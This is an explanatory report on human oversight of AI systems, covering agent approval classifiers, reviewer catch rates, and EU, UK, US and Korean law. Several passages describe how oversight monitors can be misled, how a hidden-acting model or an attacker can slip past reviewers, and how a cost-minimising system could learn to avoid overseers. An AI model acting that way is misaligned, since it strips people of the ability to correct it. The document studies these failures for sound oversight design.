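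| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted someone all 720 times. Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. But human and automated testers found ways to mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it can't be relied on to stop a model that deliberately hides what it is doing.

Anthropic's classifier also returns control to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. These systems no longer guarantee that a person sees each risky action. They replace an oversight floor with a trigger, so a person takes part only if the reviewing program detects the danger or the agent gets stuck.

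### Does a human reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

Requiring people to review decisions could make matters worse if they often fail to catch errors. Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which concerns programs that help governments make decisions such as who receives a benefit. He examined 41 policies that require human oversight.

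He argues that these policies legitimize flawed systems. Evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them, but an agency can still answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. This gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies and the companies that sell the software avoid responsibility for the harm.

The experiments partly support his first claim. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study didn't prevent discrimination, and Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands. But Yan's participants stopped about 60% of unwanted actions when they reviewed each one. People can do some kinds of oversight fairly well, so the evidence doesn't support giving up on reviewers everywhere.

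Green's second claim is about how institutions behave, which these experiments didn't test. A defender of oversight rules could reply that catching 14% of errors is better than catching none. That is true if the agency would have used the system anyway. Suppose reviewers catch a share *r* of harmful decisions, and the oversight rule changes the probability that an agency adopts a flawed system from *q₀* to *q₁*. The rule reduces expected harm only if

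q₁ · (1 − r) < q₀

With a catch rate of 13.6%, the rule does more harm than good if it raises the likelihood of adoption by more than 16%. With a catch rate of 60%, it would have to make adoption more than two and a half times as likely. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how far the promise of a human reviewer persuades agencies, courts and voters to accept systems they would otherwise reject. It also depends on how good the reviewers are, which an agency can measure before adopting the system.

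Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the plan before the agency could go ahead. This "institutional oversight" is compatible with requiring a person to take part, as long as nobody assumes that a person's involvement is enough on its own.

Critics may object that the proposal is slow and that agencies already make biased decisions without algorithms. In the Joint Research Centre's study, the professionals who had no advice favoured women and Germans, so human judgment wasn't neutral. An agency that delays a fairer program also prolongs the harm its staff are doing now. Agencies should therefore compare a program and its overseers with current practice, even if the comparison takes time.

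### Who takes the blame?

A reviewer who can't prevent a failure may still be useful to a company as someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this role to the part of a car that is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology and its makers by putting the blame on the nearest operator, who had limited control over what happened.

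Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. They had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known for weeks about the problem with the pipe that started the accident but had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error.

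Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. She objects that only they were blamed, when other people had designed the control room and decided how to maintain the plant.

The official findings on the Tempe crash only partly fit Elish's argument, because they faulted Uber as well as the operator. She chose her cases to explain the idea, so they can't establish how often operators take blame that belongs to others. She also describes how newspapers and the public assign responsibility, which may differ from what a court or safety agency concludes.

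Holding people responsible may make them check more carefully, but this helps only if careful checking would have prevented the failure. It doesn't help a driver with one second to react or a developer whose prompt shows only a file name. Before blaming an overseer, investigators could give several competent people the same information and time. If most of them also let the action through, the fault lies mainly in the design of the job.

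### Fewer and better-chosen reviews

The most obvious remedy is to ask for human approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that refers more actions to a person can be less safe, because a reviewer who has approved 300 harmless requests will probably approve a dangerous one too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an attacker could tire reviewers or give them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

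A filter can increase the share of requests that need a person's attention. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. If a person reviews everything, one request in 1,000 is dangerous. If a classifier with the error rates that Anthropic measured reviews the actions first, it flags about 40 harmless actions and eight dangerous ones. One in six of the requests the person sees is then dangerous, which is closer to the conditions under which Yan's participants did well. But about two dangerous actions never reach the person.

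For irreversible actions, designers can avoid that risk by keeping the compulsory review. Claude rated only 0.8% of almost a million actions by agents on Anthropic's platform as irreversible. If that estimate is right, a rule covering only those actions would prompt a reviewer about once every 125 actions. Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. That objection is reasonable, but it is much weaker when applied to a rule this narrow.

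What people are asked to approve also matters. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a specific action. They may find plans easier to judge, or plans may contain more to disagree with. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before they start, and that developers should make mistakes easier to undo so that people don't have to catch every problem in advance.

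People may also be better at judging what they want than at spotting technical dangers. When Anthropic's classifier missed a harmful action, it had usually detected the risk but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" proposed code changes may not want it to overwrite the history of those changes. The user is the best person to ask, and the question can be short: "This will permanently replace the old versions. Did you want that?"

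### Testing the reviewers

An organisation can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting errors, as Anthropic did. Each reviewer needs quite a few, because if someone catches 60% of 25 planted errors, their true catch rate could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower. With 100 planted errors, the margin is about 10 points. Anthropic planted only one error per tester, so its study measured the group's catch rate and can't be used to identify the careful testers.

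Planted errors might also keep people alert by giving them more requests to refuse. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, adding ten harmless tests raises the share that a reviewer should refuse to about one in 90. Anthropic used its tests only to measure attention, so its study doesn't establish whether they improve it.

Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators awake, because they would stop trusting it. She cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Planting errors to test reviewers could cause the same distrust. Telling reviewers immediately after each test that the error was planted would reduce this problem, since they could then judge the system by its real mistakes. They might still learn to recognise the tests and relax between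 them, so the planted errors have to vary and look like real ones.

Reviewers also need to know how their ordinary decisions turned out. In interviews with Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals said that without feedback they couldn't tell whether they or the program had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. A manager could use the same data to find out whether overrides make decisions better or worse.

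### Adding a second reviewer

Anthropic's study provides a rough test of whether a second reviewer catches what the first one misses, because both a person and the classifier judged each dangerous command:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, and would have meant a prompt for every command. The classifier stopped 800 of the 910 dangerous commands that the testers had approved.

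The testers were unfamiliar with the projects and had little reason to care about them, so these figures don't show that a human second reviewer is useless. They do suggest that two reviewers looking at the same text tend to miss the same things. Giving each one different information could help. Anthropic already hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that they can't bias its decision toward approval. A person could review the effects of an action, such as a list of the files it would delete, without first seeing the classifier's verdict.

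### Time and authority to refuse

Overseers need enough time for each case. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Ben Green as saying that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to review. If 300 cases arrive in a seven-hour day, a single reviewer working without a break has 84 seconds for each. If a proper review takes two minutes, that person can properly review at most 210. An organisation that doesn't hire a second reviewer accepts that some of its compulsory reviews will be superficial.

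Limiting the workload can stop attention from declining, but it can't make up for a badly designed task. If Anthropic's testers had swapped with fresh colleagues every few prompts, their catch rate might have stayed near 17%, which would still have meant missing about five out of six dangerous commands.

Overseers also have to be willing to say no. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals from their experiment, who saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a program. Without it, a reviewer who overrides the program has to defend a personal judgment against a computer's recommendation, which they could avoid by following the usual procedure and approving it.

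A manager can make refusing easier by writing down the grounds for it and not counting refusals against the reviewer. It also helps if a refusal doesn't stop all the work. When Auto-review rejects an action, it explains why, and in more than half of cases Codex finds an acceptable alternative by itself. A human reviewer could explain refusals too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, so that they don't have to refuse the same idea each time the agent rephrases it.

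## What does the law require?

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, turns part of this advice into law. Organisations that use a high-risk AI system will have to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For recruitment tools and similar systems, this duty starts on 2 December 2027.

The Act divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. Article 14 covers what the provider has to build, and Article 26 covers what the deployer has to do.

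A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. If a product is covered by an EU law listed in Annex I and needs an outside check before sale, AI that keeps it safe is high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A programming agent such as Claude Code is normally in neither group, so Article 14 does not govern its permission prompts.

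### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which has five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The duty concerns what people are able to do, so a system may comply even if nobody ever intervenes. But a stop button is not enough if the operator could never press it in time.

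The Act does not define "effectively", which makes the duty hard to check. An inspector can compare a system's accuracy or cybersecurity with a fixed threshold, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that such tests are hard to apply to human oversight. The result also depends on who oversees the system and when. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, so the same product could pass a test at the start of a session and fail it by the end.

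Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The paragraph emphasises risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. This aim does not include other benefits of asking a person, such as better training data.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Before putting the system on the market, the provider has to decide whether to build measures into it, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The Act does not define a scale of autonomy, so the provider has to justify its own judgement of how much oversight is enough.

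Paragraph 4 lists five things overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the second column are for a recruiter whose software ranks job applicants.

| The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The recruiter knows that the tool is unreliable for foreign degrees |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The recruiter knows that people tend to accept a ranking without checking it |
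| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows whether a score of 80 is a probability or a rank |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter can interview someone the tool rejected |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The recruiter can pause the tool before it sends out rejections |

None of these abilities requires the recruiter to approve each ranking. In Baum and Laux's terms, the overseer needs a working switch, and the provider may add a gate if the risk warrants one. The last ability also makes a safe fallback a legal requirement, because a system that stops halfway through a dangerous action is not in a safe state.

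Article 14 does not mention irreversible actions, but it may still require human approval for some of them. If an irreversible action takes a fraction of a second, a person can override it only beforehand. A provider that offered only a stop button would then have trouble showing that oversight was effective. This is an interpretation, and a provider could answer that other safeguards had already made the risk small.

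Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14's reference to automation bias is the first time an EU legal provision has named a cognitive bias. They found nothing in the Act's legislative history to explain why lawmakers chose only this one. Article 14 does not mention algorithm aversion, for instance, which the Joint Research Centre's experiment found. Being aware of automation bias may also make little difference, because the professionals in that experiment followed a biased program even after a warning.

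### Two people for one identification

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 comes closest to setting a strict minimum for human oversight. It covers remote biometric identification, where software identifies people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

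Suppose a stadium lawfully uses such a system, and the system matches a visitor to a list of banned fans. Security staff may not remove the visitor on that basis until two people have checked the match. The trigger is any action based on an identification, the required level of involvement is approval by two people, and the fallback is to do nothing. The stadium cannot skip the check to save money, however expensive the reviewers' time is.

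But the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception can remove the second reviewer where a mistake would do most harm. Police would probably reply that they sometimes have only seconds to act on a match.

The word "separately" also leaves room for weak checks, because paragraph 5 does not explicitly forbid showing the second reviewer the first one's answer. Under Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, the system's operator can be one of the two people, and automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks.

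The rule also applies only when the deployer acts on an identification, so nobody has to check when the system fails to recognise a banned fan.

### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the matching duties of deployers. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, stop using it temporarily if the system may present a serious risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

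Article 26's requirement of "authority" addresses the reviewers who were unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines, and its requirement of "support" could cover the reviewer who had 84 seconds for each case. But the article sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's measures. A regulator would therefore have to argue that 84 seconds was too little for the case in question.

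Laux and Ruschemeier criticise how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias. The provider must make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace, where design and context can both contribute to it. A provider can put a warning on the screen but cannot stop an employer from doubling a reviewer's caseload. Deployers must support their overseers, which partly fills this gap, though the provision does not mention the bias.

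They also doubt that authorities could prove a violation. If a recruiter accepts 95 of a tool's 100 recommendations, the recruiter may be biased or the tool may be good. To tell which, an authority would need to know the right decision in each case, and many decisions have no agreed right answer. Planting errors in the tool's recommendations partly solves this, because the investigator knows the right answer in those cases.

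Article 26 also sets something like a minimum requirement for police. When they use remote biometric identification on recorded material to search for a suspect, they need authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to judicial review. The initial identification of a suspect is exempt. Police also may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the system's output alone. This rule applies even where national law has removed the check by two people.

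Providers and deployers that break these duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

### The new timetable

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before that deadline and postponed them. According to the *Official Journal*, where the EU publishes its laws, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council took its decision on 29 June, and both signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the journal on 24 July.

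| Systems | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation gives two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that have to enforce the rules. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly buy time.

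That description fits Article 14 well, because the regulation changes the article's starting date but not its text. Article 26 is also unchanged, but other amendments affect which systems Article 14 will cover.

The Commission can now limit how Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, apply to AI in some regulated products. It may do so only where another product law gives equal or better protection, and it must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. This power covers products such as medical devices, but not systems that are high-risk only because of their use, such as recruitment tools.

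Machinery, which includes many industrial robots, moves to a part of Annex I where Article 14 does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until it has written them, nobody can tell how closely a robot maker's oversight duties will follow Article 14.

The regulation also weakens a more general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems still need the competence and training that Article 26 requires.

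### Systems sold before the deadline

A system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same, but there is no such deadline for systems intended for private companies.

Recital 39 of the new regulation extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. A provider that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline may keep selling more without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. For example, a company could sell the first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 and 10,000 more in 2029. The exemption also covers deployers, so the employers that bought those copies would not have the duties in Article 26.

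Lawyers could dispute this reading. The recital protects a type and model, but the binding article refers only to "systems" placed on the market. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, applies the phrase "placed on the market" to each individual product, not to a type. The Court of Justice has also held repeatedly that a recital cannot override the binding text. A provider would answer that the article is ambiguous and that lawmakers wrote the recital to explain it.

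The exemption might also spare a manufacturer from having to redesign and recertify a product that had been safe for years. But it gives a provider a reason to rush a system to market in 2027 and then leave its oversight tools unchanged, because a major improvement could end the exemption.

It is also unclear whether small updates end the exemption. Recital 39 protects a system whose design "remains unchanged" but requires full compliance only after a "significant change", and most software updates fall between the two. An earlier recital of the AI Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", one that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. On that reading, routine bug fixes would not end the exemption.

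### The unfinished standard

Because Article 14 is so general, providers are waiting for a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but authorities presume that a system that follows one meets the corresponding requirements. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption starts only after the Commission has reviewed the published standard and listed it in the *Official Journal*.

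The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, released that draft in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and accepted comments until 7 October.

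The draft's table of contents names three categories of oversight measure:

- retrospective review, in which a person checks decisions afterwards
- alert-triggered intervention, in which the system calls a person
- continuous monitoring, in which a person watches throughout

These resemble three arrangements from earlier sections: audits, triggers and live supervision. Approval before every action is not a separate category, which fits the reading of Article 14 as a duty to make intervention possible. For remote biometric identification, the draft has one section on preventing the use of unreviewed results and another on keeping reviewers independent. The section on independence could close the gap left by the word "separately" in paragraph 5.

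Other headings in the draft correspond to problems that experiments have found, including reaction time, overload, and systems too fast for a person to interrupt. The draft also has a section on testing for automation bias, which would go further than Article 14's requirement of awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly recommend that the standards refer to current research on how people work with AI.

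Comments on the draft may come too late to change its first edition. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies responsible for the standards, decided that AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry had a positive outcome. Comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version. If the oversight draft takes this route, it could be published with a serious flaw that a hospital or trade union had already reported. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

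The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency matters particularly for oversight because the standard may in practice settle how much human review is enough, which Parliament and the Council left open.

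But the duties no longer depend on the standard. If it is not ready by December 2027, Article 14 will apply anyway, and providers will have to find another way to show that they comply.

### The overtaking car

Article 14 does not apply directly to the car behind the parked truck. Cars are in Section B of Annex I, along with aircraft and now machinery, and most of the AI Act does not apply to these products, which have their own safety laws. Since 27 July 2026, though, the Commission has had to take Article 14's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles.

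For now, a planner in a car must meet vehicle approval rules and national traffic law. In Germany, a driver may look away from the road while an approved system drives, but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system requests it. The planner's "no supervision" level, at which the driver reads, is therefore lawful only if the driver stays ready to take over. If the car has no driver, the technical supervisor must approve any manoeuvre that would break traffic law.

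If future vehicle rules copied Article 14, a competence-aware planner would do well on some of the five abilities, because the driver can refuse a proposed manoeuvre and can brake or steer while supervising. It would do worse at helping the driver understand the system's limits, because its measure of competence mixes the car's ability with the driver's trust.

Stopping in a safe state would be the hardest requirement to meet, because the car cannot safely halt in the oncoming lane. The provider would have to either build in a different response, such as returning to the lane behind the truck, or require approval before the car pulls out.

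### The recruitment tool

Recruitment is in Annex III, so Articles 14 and 26 will apply directly to a tool that ranks applicants. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but it never exempts systems that profile people, which include tools that score applicants.

Suppose the tool receives 1,000 applications, rejects 800 by itself and sends the other 200 to a recruiter. Like the competence-aware planner, the tool counts the recruiter's time as a cost and learns from their answers which cases it can handle alone.

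Under Article 14, the recruiter must be able to understand how the tool chose the 800 applications it rejected, find any rejections that look wrong, reverse them and pause the tool. The employer must give the recruiter enough training and authority to do so. The recruiter does not have to read all 800 applications. But if the tool sends the rejections immediately and keeps no searchable list, it probably does not comply, because the recruiter cannot find the wrong decisions to reverse them.

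### Can a system that learns to ask less comply?

Article 14 does not forbid assigning a cost to human involvement. Its duties do not yet apply, so courts have not had to decide whether a system that minimizes this cost can comply. The analysis below is therefore interpretation.

The provider's best argument rests on paragraph 3 of Article 14, which requires oversight to match the risk. A planner that stops requesting human input on safe cases leaves people more time for dangerous ones. The provider could add that Article 14 protects people's ability to intervene, and that they keep this ability when the system requests input less often, since the recruiter can still open any file and overrule the tool.

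However, paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires oversight to be effective throughout the period of use. An overseer who no longer sees routine cases may lose the practice and information needed to recognise a bad one. A planner penalised for overrides also has an incentive to avoid them, although Article 14 protects the ability to override. If the planner changes its route or its cases to avoid people who object, the stop button still works, but they have fewer chances to use it.

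Article 14 requires that the recruiter be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the recruitment tool, but the tool could learn from that tendency to stop requesting confirmation. Suppose the recruiter confirms 99% of its proposed rejections without reading them. The tool would count these confirmations as evidence that its decisions match the recruiter's judgement and that oversight is unnecessary.

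Another difficulty is that the provider has to identify oversight measures before it puts the system on the market, but gated exploration lets the system gain autonomy afterwards, whenever a user approves it. Under Article 43 of the Act, changes that a system learns in use do not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A provider could therefore allow for later gains in autonomy by documenting the widest autonomy profile the system may reach and assessing its safety at that limit. If the system went beyond that limit, the provider would probably need a new assessment.

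A provider would have the strongest case that its learning system satisfies Article 14 if it penalized the system only for requesting routine help, not for being overseen. The tool could then learn to stop asking about spelling mistakes in job titles, but not to avoid the recruiter's audits. In each round, the recruiter might check a random 2% of the 800 rejections, or 16 applications, and the tool could not lower that rate. Overrides would count as corrections, never as penalties. Article 14 does not spell out any of this, and a provider might satisfy it another way.

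### Decisions made solely by a machine

The 800 automatic rejections fall under a stricter rule, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. One of the law's examples is online recruitment without any human intervention.

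Article 22 requires a person's involvement unless a contract makes the automated decision necessary, a law authorises it, or the person affected has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, that person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the Court of Justice had to decide whether producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and sent the score to a bank, which refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. On 7 December 2023, the court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score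 led to a refusal in almost all cases.

The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned never invokes it. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank often could not explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would not be responsible for the decision.

The ruling makes it risky to add a person who only clicks "approve". If the recruiter confirms all 800 rejections in an hour, each takes 4.5 seconds, and a court could find that the tool had really decided. It could also hold the tool's provider responsible for the scores, as happened to SCHUFA. The ruling concerned credit scores, so applying it to hiring would extend it, and an employer could try to show that its recruiter often departs from the ranking. Overriding the tool as often as the Joint Research Centre's professionals did would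 be good evidence of this.

The GDPR and the AI Act therefore protect different things. A tool might satisfy Article 14 because a recruiter can stop it at any time, yet violate Article 22 because no recruiter took part in the rejections. A recruiter who makes every decision personally may satisfy Article 22 but use a tool whose faults nobody can detect, which Article 14 would not allow. The AI Act's exemption for older systems doesn't affect the GDPR.

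### Rules outside the EU

Laws elsewhere also differ in the part they give to people. The table compares them with the European rules.

| Rule | What it demands of people |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(1) to (4) | Ability to understand, override and stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Approval by two people |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Involvement in the decision, or later review on request |
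| German road traffic act, driver on board | Presence and readiness to take over |
| German road traffic act, driverless car | Approval of unlawful manoeuvres |
| UK data protection law since 2026 | Later review on request, for most decisions |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Ability to exercise judgement; prior approval of some weapon systems |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Human supervision, in no fixed form |

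The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. Under changes that took effect in February 2026, organisations may make most significant decisions automatically, as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The UK law defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a reviewer who clicks without reading would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

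The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each target. A ship's defences may have to shoot down several missiles within seconds, but a commander can exercise judgement beforehand by deciding when to switch them on and what they may attack.

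The directive does set something close to a minimum for human oversight. A weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing.

Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive weapons under human supervision are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

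South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, almost two years before Article 14 applies to anyone. It requires human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, along with risk management, explanations and records. High-impact areas include transport, recruitment and loan decisions, so the Act could cover both the overtaking car and the recruitment tool. It does not specify when a person must approve a decision or how quickly they must be able to stop a system.

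The Korean duty falls on companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. An employer that only uses a recruitment tool may therefore have no duty equivalent to Article 26, even though the employer decides how much time its recruiters get. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.
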